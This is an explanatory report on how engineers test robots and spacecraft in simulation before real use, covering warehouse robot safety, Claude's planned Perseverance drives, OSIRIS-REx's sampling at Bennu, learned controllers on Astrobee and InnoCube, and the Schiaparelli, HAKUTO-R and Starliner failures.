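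These standards do not yet fully cover humanoid robots. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, before suitable standards are ready.

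### Should AI be responsible for safety?

Michael Bearman, who has been an executive at the robot maker Vecna Robotics, argues in a July 2026 EHS Today article that the system that stops a warehouse robot must be independent of the AI and follow rules that people can verify. In Bearman's view, AI can still choose routes and adapt to congestion. But nobody fully understands how an AI system will behave in every situation, and a mistake could involve a 3,000-pound vehicle moving among workers.

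SafeWorld, a vendor with an interest in promoting predictive testing, argues that physical tests are too slow and expensive to cover the many rare situations a robot may face. It says operators therefore rely on cages and speed limits, which make robots less productive. Its announcement includes an endorsement from a robot company but no comparison between simulated encounters and real ones.

Bearman objects to AI deciding whether a moving robot should stop, while SafeWorld sells tests that engineers run beforehand. An operator can use those tests to look for hazards and still fit an independent scanner, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. They do conflict if the operator removes a fence or raises a speed limit because the simulated tests went well. Errors in the simulator can then lead to injuries, so the operator needs evidence that it predicts them.

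Negri proposes a protective layer in which a supervisor would check for unfamiliar sensor readings, failing sensors and slow responses, and use a virtual model to predict risks. It could then slow the robot down, whereas the baseline design can only continue or make an emergency stop. In one of Negri's hazard scenarios, a change in lighting reduces the accuracy of the robot's perception from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over three months. Engineers would miss this decline if they repeated tests only after software updates, because the software has not changed.

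Bearman would probably still object to the design's reliance on AI perception to detect hazards. The target is a detection rate of at least 98 percent across 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow up to 1,000 misses. That may be acceptable for an additional safeguard, but not for the only system that can stop the robot. If the supervisor can slow the robot but cannot override an independent scanner, the scanner still provides protection when the supervisor misses a hazard.

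Stopping can also be dangerous, because hard braking can throw off a load. Braking at 4 metres per second squared would stop the example robot in 0.8 metres instead of 1.44, but a box with a friction coefficient of 0.3 would start to slide at about 2.9 metres per second squared. Even if the scanner detects a person correctly, the stop it triggers could therefore drop a box on them. Engineers can limit the braking and lengthen the protective field, or secure the load. They can compare these options in simulation before testing the best one with real boxes.

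Humanoids are harder to make safe. Bearman points out that a wheeled robot stays where it is when it loses power, whereas a humanoid weighing up to 150 pounds falls over. *Humanoid Robot Safety*, from Synapticon, which sells safety technology, makes the same point about cutting power to a robot's motors, a standard way to make an arm safe. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, which describes a design built on Synapticon's motor drives, proposes a safety zone that changes with the area the robot could fall into. A fixed zone would have to be large enough for the worst fall, and the robot could then hardly work beside anyone.

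Prediction is most useful here because the usual fallback may itself cause harm. But AI doesn't have to choose the response during an emergency. Engineers can use simulation to design a simple one in advance, then test it on the real machine. For example, a robot that lowers itself has less far to fall, and Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

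### What injury records can show

Accident records can reveal hazards that engineers left out of their simulations. EHS Today describes a 2018 incident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers received treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. Bearman says that the robot did exactly what it was designed to do, but that the safety system did not account for the robot's cargo. A scanner that detects people would not have prevented this, and neither would a traffic simulator that treats all packages identically. Engineers could add leaking chemicals to their test scenarios.

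It is much harder to learn from such records whether simulation prevents injuries, because they don't include accidents that simulated tests prevented. Operators who invest in simulation may also install better scanners or keep people farther from robots, and any of these could explain a lower injury rate. Overall injury rates also include lifting strains, which could increase if smoother robot traffic brought workers more items per hour.

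Serious accidents are also too rare for simple comparisons. The count of at least 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017 averages fewer than two a year. If one group of warehouses used simulated safety tests and had 10 injuries, while a similar group without them had 20, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Field trials have the same limitation. Negri plans to follow more than 10,000 simulated scenarios with a 30-day trial of 10 robots, then a six-month trial of 120. If the 120 robots ran day and night, they would log about 525,000 robot-hours. If they injured no one in that time, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that the injury rate was below about six per million robot-hours. At that upper limit, a million robots running all year would cause about 50,000 injuries.

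More informative records would include near misses, the hours robots worked around people, and whether a simulated test had already covered each situation. Investigators could then compare the simulator's predictions with what happened, including in the many encounters where nobody was hurt.

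## Spacecraft plans and controllers tested in simulation, then flown

Engineers can test a spaceflight simulation directly by comparing its predictions with telemetry from the spacecraft. Some teams rehearse a plan on Earth before sending it to the spacecraft, while others train a controller entirely in simulation before letting it steer the real machine. The missions described here largely succeeded, but most encountered something the simulation had left out.

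### Claude's route across Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes that Claude, an AI model, had planned. A radio signal took about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth could steer it past an obstacle. A bad route can strand a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit, an earlier rover that drove into a sand trap in 2009.

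The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the Perseverance rover for NASA, reports in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that Claude analysed orbital photographs and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path with waypoints. Waypoints are fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic, Claude's developer, adds in *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* that Claude built the path in ten-metre segments, then critiqued and revised it.

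JPL ran the resulting commands through its digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, which it says was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says JPL also used the simulation to check the rover's projected positions and look for hazards along the route. The number of variables indicates how thoroughly engineers examined the simulated drive, but it doesn't measure how well the simulated ground matched Mars. If a patch of loose sand is missing from the map, the twin will simulate a drive over firm ground.

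JPL's engineers checked the plans against photographs of the ground that the rover had taken and Claude had not seen. The photographs gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. JPL's announcement says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but according to Anthropic's account, that is true only of the draft.

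The rover's AutoNav software made the last decisions, steering around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's reconstruction of the second drive shows the paths it evaluated. AutoNav can respond to a rock that is missing from the orbital map, but it is limited to what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead.

The two successful drives don't show how safe Claude's draft would have been without these safeguards, and they are too few to show whether Claude's routes are as safe as those of human planners. The more immediate benefit is speed, as Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes.

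### How OSIRIS-REx decided whether to touch an asteroid

NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached the asteroid Bennu in December 2018 to collect a sample. Bennu is only about 500 metres across and has very weak gravity. The spacecraft was to touch the surface with the end of a robotic arm, release a burst of nitrogen to stir up dust and gravel, catch some of it and leave within seconds. During the attempt, Bennu would be about 200 million miles from Earth and a radio signal would take about 18 minutes each way, so the spacecraft had to decide for itself whether to go through with the contact.

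Before launch, engineers designed OSIRIS-REx's descent to reach a site 25 metres in radius. Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, report that the asteroid's surface turned out to be much rockier than expected, with no hazard-free site larger than 8 metres in radius.

The team used Monte Carlo simulation to predict where the spacecraft would touch down, repeating the descent many times with random errors in position, speed and thrust. In simulations run before launch, nearly all the contacts were within 17 to 20 metres of the target. That was accurate enough for the original site but not for one of 8 metres.

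To improve on this, engineers replaced cautious assumptions about the thrusters and navigation with measurements from the flight so far. They also replaced the original laser navigation, which measured the distance to the surface but did not directly show how far the spacecraft had drifted sideways. The new method, Natural Feature Tracking, compared camera images with stored models of Bennu's landmarks. With these changes, nearly all simulated contacts at Nightingale, the chosen site, were within 8.1 metres of the target. The engineers calculated this figure with every thruster working, and would have had to recalculate it if one had failed.

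The predicted spread was still as wide as the largest safe sites. The team therefore gave the spacecraft a way to abandon the attempt. OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), the mission's timeline for the day, and Berry and colleagues' paper set out the descent:

1. More than four hours before contact, the spacecraft left orbit. Its path would miss the asteroid if the next engine burn failed.
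2. With 23 minutes left, the software predicted where the spacecraft would be at a checkpoint 125 metres above the site, and adjusted the next two burns accordingly.
3. The first of these burns sent the spacecraft down towards the surface. The second, at a height of about 50 metres, matched its sideways speed to Bennu's rotation. After that it fell freely, with no further corrections.
4. At a height of 5 metres, the software compared the predicted contact point with a map of hazards and either continued or backed away.

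For the last step, the software did not simply ask whether the predicted point was on safe ground. It calculated how likely the spacecraft was to touch a hazard, allowing for uncertainty in the prediction:

$$P_{\text{unsafe}}=\int_{\text{hazards}}p(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability density of contact at each point on the surface, and the integral gives the total probability of contact with hazardous ground. If the total exceeded a threshold, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and leave. In their analysis, Berry and colleagues set the threshold so that the overall chance of an unsafe contact at the site was 0.5 percent, half the limit in the mission's requirements.

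The spacecraft was falling at about 10 centimetres per second, so a decision at 5 metres left roughly 50 seconds before contact. An abort would have ended that attempt, but NASASpaceflight's *TAG, you’re it; OSIRIS-REx collects sample at asteroid Bennu* (2020) explains that it would have taken the spacecraft into a safe, stable orbit. Because the spacecraft could abort, many possible navigation errors would have caused delays rather than irreversible failures.

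The team also practised at Bennu, with descents that turned back before reaching the surface. These rehearsals let engineers check the landmark models against real images and lighting. Earlier tests on Earth, described in *Ground Testing of Digital Terrain Models* (2022), had shown that the software could recognize landmarks only if the models included the brightness of each part of the surface as well as the terrain's shape.

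After simulations and rehearsals, the spacecraft touched Bennu on 20 October 2020, within 1 metre of its target. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (Norman, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contact was 3.5 centimetres and 1.4 seconds from the software's prediction. The position error was well within the 1.27 metres that engineers had allowed for when choosing a site.

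### A surface much weaker than expected

The practice descents could not test what would happen once the arm touched the ground. Walsh, Ballouz and colleagues (2022), in *Near-zero cohesion and loose packing of Bennu’s near subsurface*, reconstructed the contact from camera images and the spacecraft's measured acceleration. The gas release came less than a second after contact. By then the sampling head had sunk 6 to 7 centimetres, and the surface had pushed back with no more than 10 to 15 newtons, about the weight of 1 to 1.5 litres of water on Earth.

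KinetX, the navigation contractor, says in *Precision at 200 Million Miles* that the head kept sinking and was nearly 50 centimetres deep by the time the thrusters reversed its motion. The spacecraft began to back away after about six seconds of contact. With nothing in the way, it would have travelled only 60 centimetres in that time at its original speed. Dante Lauretta, who led the mission, said in University of Arizona News' *OSIRIS-REx scientists* that the surface particles "act more like a fluid than a solid". According to the same article, the spacecraft would have sunk into the asteroid without the thrusters.

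Walsh and colleagues used a physics simulator to work out why, modelling the surface as a bed of grains that rub against one another and sometimes stick. In the simulations, the result of contact depends on how tightly the grains are packed. If they fill no more than about half of the space, the force stays below about 60 newtons and the head sinks steadily. If they fill at least 60 percent and don't slide past one another easily, the force exceeds 60 newtons and the head stops within a few centimetres. Nobody had directly measured the packing on an asteroid like Bennu, so the team could not have predicted the outcome even with a simulator whose physics was accurate.

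For loosely packed grains, the simulations gave a formula for the largest force:

$$F=0.62\,\tan(\varphi)\,\rho\,U^{4/3}$$

In this formula $\rho$ is the density of the surface layer, $U$ is the speed of contact, and $\varphi$ is the steepest angle at which the material can rest without sliding. Walsh and colleagues set this angle at 40 degrees, based on the steepest slopes near the site. At 0.1 metres per second, a force of 10 to 15 newtons implies a density of about 440 to 600 kilograms per cubic metre, roughly half the asteroid's average of 1,190. At that average density, the formula would give a force of about 29 newtons.

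The researchers chose the density to fit the measured force, so the close fit does not by itself validate the simulator. The size of the crater that the sampling left provides stronger support, because it independently led to a similar density.

The automatic abort also did not account for the weak surface. The hazard maps in Berry and colleagues' analysis covered boulders and hills that could tip the spacecraft or obstruct its departure, but not ground that might give way. The 0.5 percent figure was therefore only the chance of touching a mapped hazard and excluded other ways of losing the spacecraft.

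A planned burn protected the spacecraft. Engineers had made it strong enough for the spacecraft to escape Bennu's gravity in every worst-case contact they considered. The burn ended the sinking without relying on a correct prediction of how firm the surface was.

*Mobilization of Unconsolidated Granular Material on Asteroid (101955) Bennu by Spacecraft Interaction* analyses how thruster exhaust moved loose material on Bennu, and argues that a spacecraft could use its thrusters this way to measure a surface without touching it. Engineers on a future mission might then be able to put the measured strength into their simulator before committing to contact.

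### Varying the simulator during training

Engineers wrote the rules that guided OSIRIS-REx down to Bennu. A controller can instead learn its rules by trial and error in a simulator, but those rules may work only in that simulator. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the controller tolerates errors in them. For example, a simulated robot that has to walk on floors of varying friction can't come to depend on one exact value.

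Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained two controllers in simulation and tested them on a real four-legged robot. Each controller trained for about 11 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Both were trained with varied body parts and balance, but only one was also trained with varied friction coefficients, from 0.6 to 1.0. The other's was fixed at 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet that stood in for ice, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction controller and in none with the other. If the two controllers were equally good, all three falls would still occur with the fixed-friction one about one time in ten, so this result alone is only suggestive.

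In tests on a slope at an indoor imitation of the lunar surface, a controller trained on flat ground without any variation fell in nine of ten trials, usually within a couple of seconds. A second, trained with varied friction but never on a slope, fell in some trials and succeeded in others. A third, trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, either crossed the slope or stopped partway. Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to stop because the training penalized falls.

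On flat ground in the same facility, all three controllers performed about equally well, so a test there would not have revealed that one of them would nearly always fall on a slope. Training with varied friction helped a little with slopes, but training on slopes helped much more. Engineers who use domain randomization therefore still have to anticipate most of the ways the real world may differ from their simulator.

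### Astrobee's path from simulator to space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres on a side, that uses electric fans to fly inside the International Space Station. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its standard motion controller with a small neural network. The network takes in the robot's speed, rotation and distance from a target position and orientation, and sets how hard the robot pushes and turns.

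Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained the controller in 10,000 simultaneous copies of a simulated weightless environment, as they describe in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*. At first, each simulated robot had to move to a point a fixed distance away without turning. Once it could do this reliably, it advanced to the next of 22 levels. Later levels varied the target's orientation, then its position and finally the robot's mass. The team varied the mass because they did not know whether the real robot would be carrying equipment when deployed.

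The researchers compared this staged training with a version that practised a wide range of movements from the start. A simulated attempt succeeded if the robot came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target. The robot's normal mass is 9.1 kilograms.

| Training | Success at normal mass | Mass varied by up to 2 kg | Mass varied by up to 9.1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stages | 9.8% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
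| In stages (the version flown) | 92.0% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| In stages, with large changes in mass from the first level | 95.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

The large gain came from staged training as a whole. Variation in mass can't account for most of it, because the version trained without stages did almost as badly at normal mass as at other masses. Even the version that flew failed in about 8 percent of attempts in the simulator where it was trained.

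The team tested that version in four stages:

1. **The training simulator.** This produced the success rates in the table.
2. **NASA's Astrobee simulator.** It runs the robot's own flight software, so it could reveal whether the new controller worked with the rest of the system. In a simulated undocking, the robot slightly overshot its target and turned more than it did under the standard controller.
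3. **A granite table on Earth.** A real Astrobee floated on a thin cushion of air. It could slide in two directions and turn about one axis, but could not move up or down. It drifted sideways, as it had in simulation, but stayed within the permitted error both with and without its robotic arm attached.
4. **The space station.** Here the robot could move and turn in every direction.

Each stage added something the previous one lacked, but only the flight combined real hardware with free movement in all directions.

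Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer*, report that the robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes during its flight on 27 May 2025. It undocked, turned, moved forward and lined up with its dock, but its first attempt to dock failed. The robot's software detected that the position error had exceeded its limit and switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked while out of contact with the ground.

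Chapin and colleagues could not establish why the first docking failed, but they suspect that the station's movement caused the robot to misjudge its own position. If so, the controller may have responded correctly to incorrect information. Simulating the controller with accurate positions would not have revealed this weakness, which the shelf planner also had with misplaced boxes.

The learned controller was less accurate than the standard one in simulation, on the granite table and in flight. When undocking, the robot went slightly past its target in NASA's simulator but stopped short of it in flight. Both errors were within the limits.

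Stewart and colleagues believe their other simulated results would also have held up on the station if there had been time to test them. The flight only weakly supports this, because seven successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47 to over 99 percent, even if the manoeuvres were independent and equally difficult.

### InnoCube and its unreliable wheels

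InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities developed and launched in January 2025. It turns using reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel inside the satellite, the satellite rotates the other way. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in simulation to control the wheels. They first tested it in orbit on 30 October 2025, when it turned the satellite to its target orientation in just under two minutes.

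A controller needs to allow for uncertainty in a satellite's moments of inertia, which describe how strongly it resists turning about each axis. During training, the researchers varied these by up to 15 percent in either direction. This range was generous, since their best estimates differed from the design figures by no more than 2.5 percent. But the researchers chose the range themselves, so it has no stated probability of containing the true values, unlike a conformal margin, which is calculated from past errors.

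The team also measured sensor noise in a vacuum chamber and increased it by 20 percent for the simulation. Later training varied the satellite's starting rotation and allowed for errors of up to 25 percent in correcting its unexpectedly strong magnetism.

In orbit, the satellite differed from the simulation in several ways:

- After being switched on, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to start responding, and the delay differed from wheel to wheel.
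- At low speeds, a wheel sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds and then changed speed abruptly.
- The measured speed of a wheel could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute when the satellite's orientation showed no such change.
- Only one of the two sets of magnetic coils was available to counteract the satellite's own magnetism, because the team had cancelled a software update for safety reasons.

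Training included a range of magnetic errors wide enough to cover the missing coils, but it did not include the delays and jumps in the wheels. Djebko and colleagues could have added these to the simulator and retrained the controller, but chose not to because they wanted to see whether it would work in conditions it had not been trained on.

It did cope, though more slowly than predicted. In seven manoeuvres on 17 December, the satellite always came within 1 degree of its target on every axis. This took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulations of the same manoeuvres. On average, the real satellite took about twice as long. The delay did no harm here, but a timing error that large in a simulator could be dangerous if the manoeuvre had a deadline.

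Feedback probably explains much of this success. The controller measured the satellite's orientation and rotation once a second and chose a new command each time, so when a wheel responded late, the controller could correct the effects once the wheel began to respond. A single irreversible action, such as a burst of thrust just before landing, may leave no time for corrections.

The satellite's standard controller reached the same 1-degree target in only three of seven manoeuvres. Engineers had designed it for tasks that needed accuracy no finer than 17 degrees and had not tuned it for precision, so the result doesn't show that learned controllers are better. Djebko and colleagues offer the figures as context rather than as a direct comparison.

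The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's gyroscopes, which measure how fast it turns. InnoCube has no camera for checking its direction against the stars, so software estimated its orientation by adding up the measured rotation. If the gyroscopes were slightly wrong, the satellite could have drifted from its target without the error appearing in its data.

### The Safety Cage

Djebko and colleagues supplemented simulation with a Safety Cage to keep InnoCube safe. It consists of fixed limits and a monitoring program that runs separately from the controller. Some of the limits restrict what the controller can do, such as how fast it can spin the wheels. The monitor switches the AI controller off if the satellite's measurements exceed a limit.

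The team limited the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees per second because faster rotation could strain its flexible antennas and interfere with communication. They chose the limits after listing how the equipment or software might fail and how serious each failure would be. They also restricted each experiment to 15 minutes.

After a shutdown, the satellite goes into an idle state and sends no commands to its wheels or coils. This works as a fallback because the solar panels on all its long sides generate enough power even while it tumbles. Operators can then take as long as they need to find the fault before starting another experiment.

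The operators tightened the limits after uploading the controller but before its first test. The controller's training had included no limit on rotation, so a large turn might have triggered a shutdown even if nothing was wrong. The researchers therefore trained it further, penalising turns faster than 10 degrees per second. This left enough margin below the 20-degree limit that the Safety Cage did not have to correct the controller's ordinary behaviour.

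The Safety Cage is simpler than the latent safety filters that researchers have tested on robot arms. It responds after a measurement has passed a limit, rather than predicting whether an action will lead to failure. This is acceptable only because InnoCube can briefly exceed the limit without lasting damage. An advantage of this design is that the monitor does not share the simulator's errors. However, it uses some of the same sensors as the controller, so a gyroscope that underestimated rotation could cause errors in both.

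No experiment triggered the Safety Cage. That is a good sign for the controller, but the flights therefore did not test whether the shutdown works in orbit when something goes wrong. Astrobee's switch to its standard controller did work the one time the robot needed it.

### What two flights can show

Very few learned controllers have flown in space. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review from November, examined 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to spacecraft and planetary rovers. They assigned each paper to one category of testing:

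| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical testbed on the ground | 4 |
| Real equipment linked to a simulation | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with random or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| Detailed physical simulation | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The three papers in the first row describe only two demonstrations, because two cover the same Astrobee flight and the third covers InnoCube. In an earlier project on the European satellite OPS-SAT, engineers tested the necessary software connections in orbit, but the learned controller never steered the satellite. The review does not count the Perseverance drives or the descent to Bennu, since neither used a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

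The two flights show that a controller trained only in simulation can work in space, even if the simulator is wrong about some of the hardware, and that it can run on a small flight computer. InnoCube's controller took about 38 milliseconds to choose each command and had one second to do so.

These few flight tests can't establish how often such controllers fail. InnoCube's controller succeeded in all 13 manoeuvres of its two main series. If those manoeuvres were independent, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 21 percent of similar ones. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below 1 percent, OSIRIS-REx's limit for unsafe contact, they would need about 300 successes in a row. Manoeuvres by the same satellite on the same day are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

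Neither flight showed that the mission needed a learned controller. Astrobee's learned controller was less accurate than the one it replaced. Chapin and colleagues argue that learned controllers will have an advantage in harder tasks, such as handling an object of unknown weight or recovering from a failed thruster, and that engineers could train one for a new task within hours. But they acknowledge that learned controllers do not yet offer the assurance that engineers get from analysing conventional ones mathematically.

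These experiments were possible because the risk was low. Astrobee could stop in mid-air and return control to its standard software, and InnoCube could tumble harmlessly until its operators intervened. Starting in such settings is sensible because researchers can learn from a failure and try again. But a landing spacecraft has no such fallback, and several landers have crashed despite extensive simulation.

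## Space failures that simulation did not foresee

Two landers have crashed, and a third spacecraft has missed its destination, after engineers had simulated the flights extensively. Investigators later identified what the simulations had left out, though some investigators were more independent than others. The European Space Agency (ESA) appointed an inquiry board that included outside experts, NASA and Boeing jointly investigated their test flight, and the Japanese company ispace analysed its own first crash.

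### Schiaparelli's parachute and its rotation sensor

Schiaparelli was a test lander that ESA built to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission. It entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016 and hit the ground about five minutes later at roughly 540 kilometres per hour.

*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, explains that an end-to-end simulator was the engineers' only tool for checking the whole landing in advance. It combined models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors and thrusters, and ran the descent many times with random variations. The report describes this as standard practice, which NASA also follows, but warns that "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything".

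One of the two serious mistakes in Schiaparelli's simulator was in its parachute model. When a parachute opens at about twice the speed of sound, its canopy's area grows and shrinks, which makes the pull on the lander fluctuate. The model left this out, so the simulated lander swung more gently than the real one.

The other mistake concerned the sensor that measured how fast the lander was rotating. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) gives the sensor's limit as about 187.5 degrees per second. Above that speed the sensor saturated, so it could no longer measure the true rate, and it raised a warning flag. Engineers expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up for about a second. Nobody had recorded the true duration when the sensor was accepted, and after delivery nobody tested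 how it behaved when saturated.

The two mistakes combined as follows:

1. About a second after the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the sensor could measure. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate. In reality it was swinging back and forth.
2. The software added up this assumed rotation and arrived at an orientation that was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.
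3. The swinging died down, and the radar began to measure the distance to the ground correctly. The software used the wrong orientation to convert this distance into a height, and got a negative number.
4. The software released the parachute and fired the thrusters. Three seconds later it switched them off, when they should have run for about 30.
5. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres.

At the maximum rate, an error of 165 degrees takes about 0.88 seconds to build up. In 15 milliseconds, the error would have been only $187.5\times0.015\approx2.8$ degrees. To find the height $h$, the software multiplied the radar distance $s$ by the cosine of the estimated angle from vertical, $\alpha$:

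$$h=s\cos\alpha$$

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres becomes a height of about −3.9 kilometres. With an error of 2.8 degrees, the height would have been wrong by only about 5 metres.

The negative height also explains why the thrusters stopped so early. The software switched them off when the lander's total energy fell below a threshold. Per kilogram, that energy is

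$$\frac{E}{m}=\frac{v^2}{2}+gh$$

where $v$ is the lander's speed and $g$ is the strength of gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars. At 79 metres per second, the descent speed that Aboudan and colleagues estimate from the radar data, the first term is about 3,100 joules. At a height of −3.9 kilometres, the second is about −14,000. The total was therefore far below zero, and the software shut the thrusters down as soon as its rules allowed.

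In this accident, the first claim to fail was that the simulator predicts the outcomes that matter for harm. Before the flight, some simulated runs produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second. The sensor's limit was about 25 percent higher, but this apparent margin depended on the faulty parachute model. When NASA's experts simulated the same parachute with their own model, many runs exceeded the limit.

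More real testing would not necessarily have helped. The project had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop test, but the inquiry concluded that it would not have revealed the violent motion. The test would have taken place below the speed of sound, and the motion becomes severe only at much higher speeds. A bench test of the rotation sensor would have been more useful. According to Tolker-Nielsen, the landing would probably have succeeded despite the parachute model if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

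### HAKUTO-R Mission 1 and the crater rim

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. The descent began at a height of about 100 kilometres and followed the plan for roughly an hour. The lander tracked its height with a laser rangefinder, which measured the distance to the ground, and an inertial unit, which tracked the lander's movements. At first, their height estimates matched.

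The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The rangefinder correctly showed a sudden increase in height. The software's own estimate did not jump, because it relied on an inertial unit, which cannot sense the ground. ispace (2023) says that the software treated the discrepancy as a sensor fault and rejected the rangefinder's readings from then on. When the software estimated the height as zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending at less than 1 metre per second until it ran out of fuel.

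A free fall of 5 kilometres on the Moon takes about 80 seconds and ends at about 127 metres per second. This fits the impact speed of more than 100 metres per second that SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing. The height error is harder to explain, because the cliff accounts for only 3 of the 5 kilometres. The rest may have built up as the inertial estimate drifted without the rangefinder to correct it, but ispace did not say in its announcement whether this happened.

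ispace originally planned to put the lander down in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It switched to Atlas crater after the critical design review in February 2021, the review that settles a spacecraft's detailed design. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said the company wanted "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for itself and its customers. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* says the final site was chosen one month before the December 2022 launch, but Quartz says it was chosen months before.

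ispace had run numerous landing simulations, and according to jatan.space they used real lunar terrain. But most of the testing was for the plain. The company concluded that the simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route.

The rehearsed situation did not match the real one, though the simulator may have predicted a landing on the plain very well. Asked whether the lander could have succeeded there, Ujiie called the question hypothetical but told reporters that "we might have had a chance". Repeating the old simulations would not have exposed the fault, but a single run across the crater rim might have.

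### When two measurements disagree

Schiaparelli's software compared its radar readings with its inertial estimates, and the two did not match for more than five seconds. HAKUTO-R's software also detected a gap between its rangefinder readings and its own estimate. In both cases the inertial estimate was wrong, but the designers had prepared only for a fault in the instrument that measured the distance to the ground.

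HAKUTO-R's program then discarded the rangefinder's readings. Schiaparelli's still used the radar, because its designers had considered landing impossible without it, but combined the radar's correct distances with the wrong orientation. Neither lander had a working fallback, because each fallback relied on the estimate that had gone wrong. By contrast, OSIRIS-REx's escape burn from Bennu worked without a correct prediction of the asteroid's surface.

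Schiaparelli had enough information to detect the error. Its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander were upside down. Aboudan and colleagues later compared the lengths of the radar's four beams and calculated that the lander was tilted by about 20 degrees in one reading and 5 degrees in another. The inquiry believed that software could have used the radar in this way during the descent, and that Schiaparelli might still have landed safely. The software would have had time, because about 85 seconds passed between the saturation and the release of the parachute.

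Tolker-Nielsen recommends adding simple plausibility checks. The software should reject a negative height, for example, or a height that changes from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. HAKUTO-R's filter was also a plausibility check. ispace had added it to protect the lander from a broken sensor, but it rejected a sudden change that was real.

A check that rejects sudden changes in height readings is safe over a plain but can reject a true reading when the lander crosses a cliff. A check that rejects negative heights depends much less on where the lander is. Engineers need to test such checks against unusual but true readings as well as false ones. They also need to decide what the spacecraft should do after a check fails, because detecting the disagreement was not enough to save either lander.

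### Starliner's clock and its missing thruster map

Boeing's Starliner is a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. It made its first orbital test flight, without a crew, in December 2019. Soon after separating from its rocket, it failed to fire its engines in time to enter the planned orbit. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that the capsule no longer had enough fuel to reach the station. It landed safely in New Mexico two days after launch.

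Starliner's clock was wrong by 11 hours because the capsule copied the time from its rocket before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. The capsule's software therefore carried out manoeuvres for a different point in the mission. A fault in the radio link then made it harder for ground controllers to intervene.

Boeing had tested the software in separate segments. John Mulholland, who managed the Starliner programme, said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that a continuous test from launch to docking would have taken more than a day, so the team thought it "more logical to break these mission phases into chunks". The launch test ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. Mulholland said that if the test had continued to the first engine burn, engineers would have seen the capsule miss it.

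Each segment of a mission can pass its own test even if the segments do not fit together. The launch test ended with the wrong time on the clock, and the tests of later phases presumably began with the right one. The engine burn in orbit could then work every time in the laboratory and fail in flight, because the action Starliner carried out was not the one engineers had rehearsed.

After this error led engineers to review the software for the rest of the flight while Starliner was still in orbit, they found another serious fault. Before returning to Earth, the crew capsule separates from a service module, which has its own thrusters. The software needed one map of thrusters and valves for the joined spacecraft and another for the service module alone, but contained only the first. Without the correct map, the service module could have hit the crew capsule after they separated. Engineers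 sent up a correction about three hours before landing.

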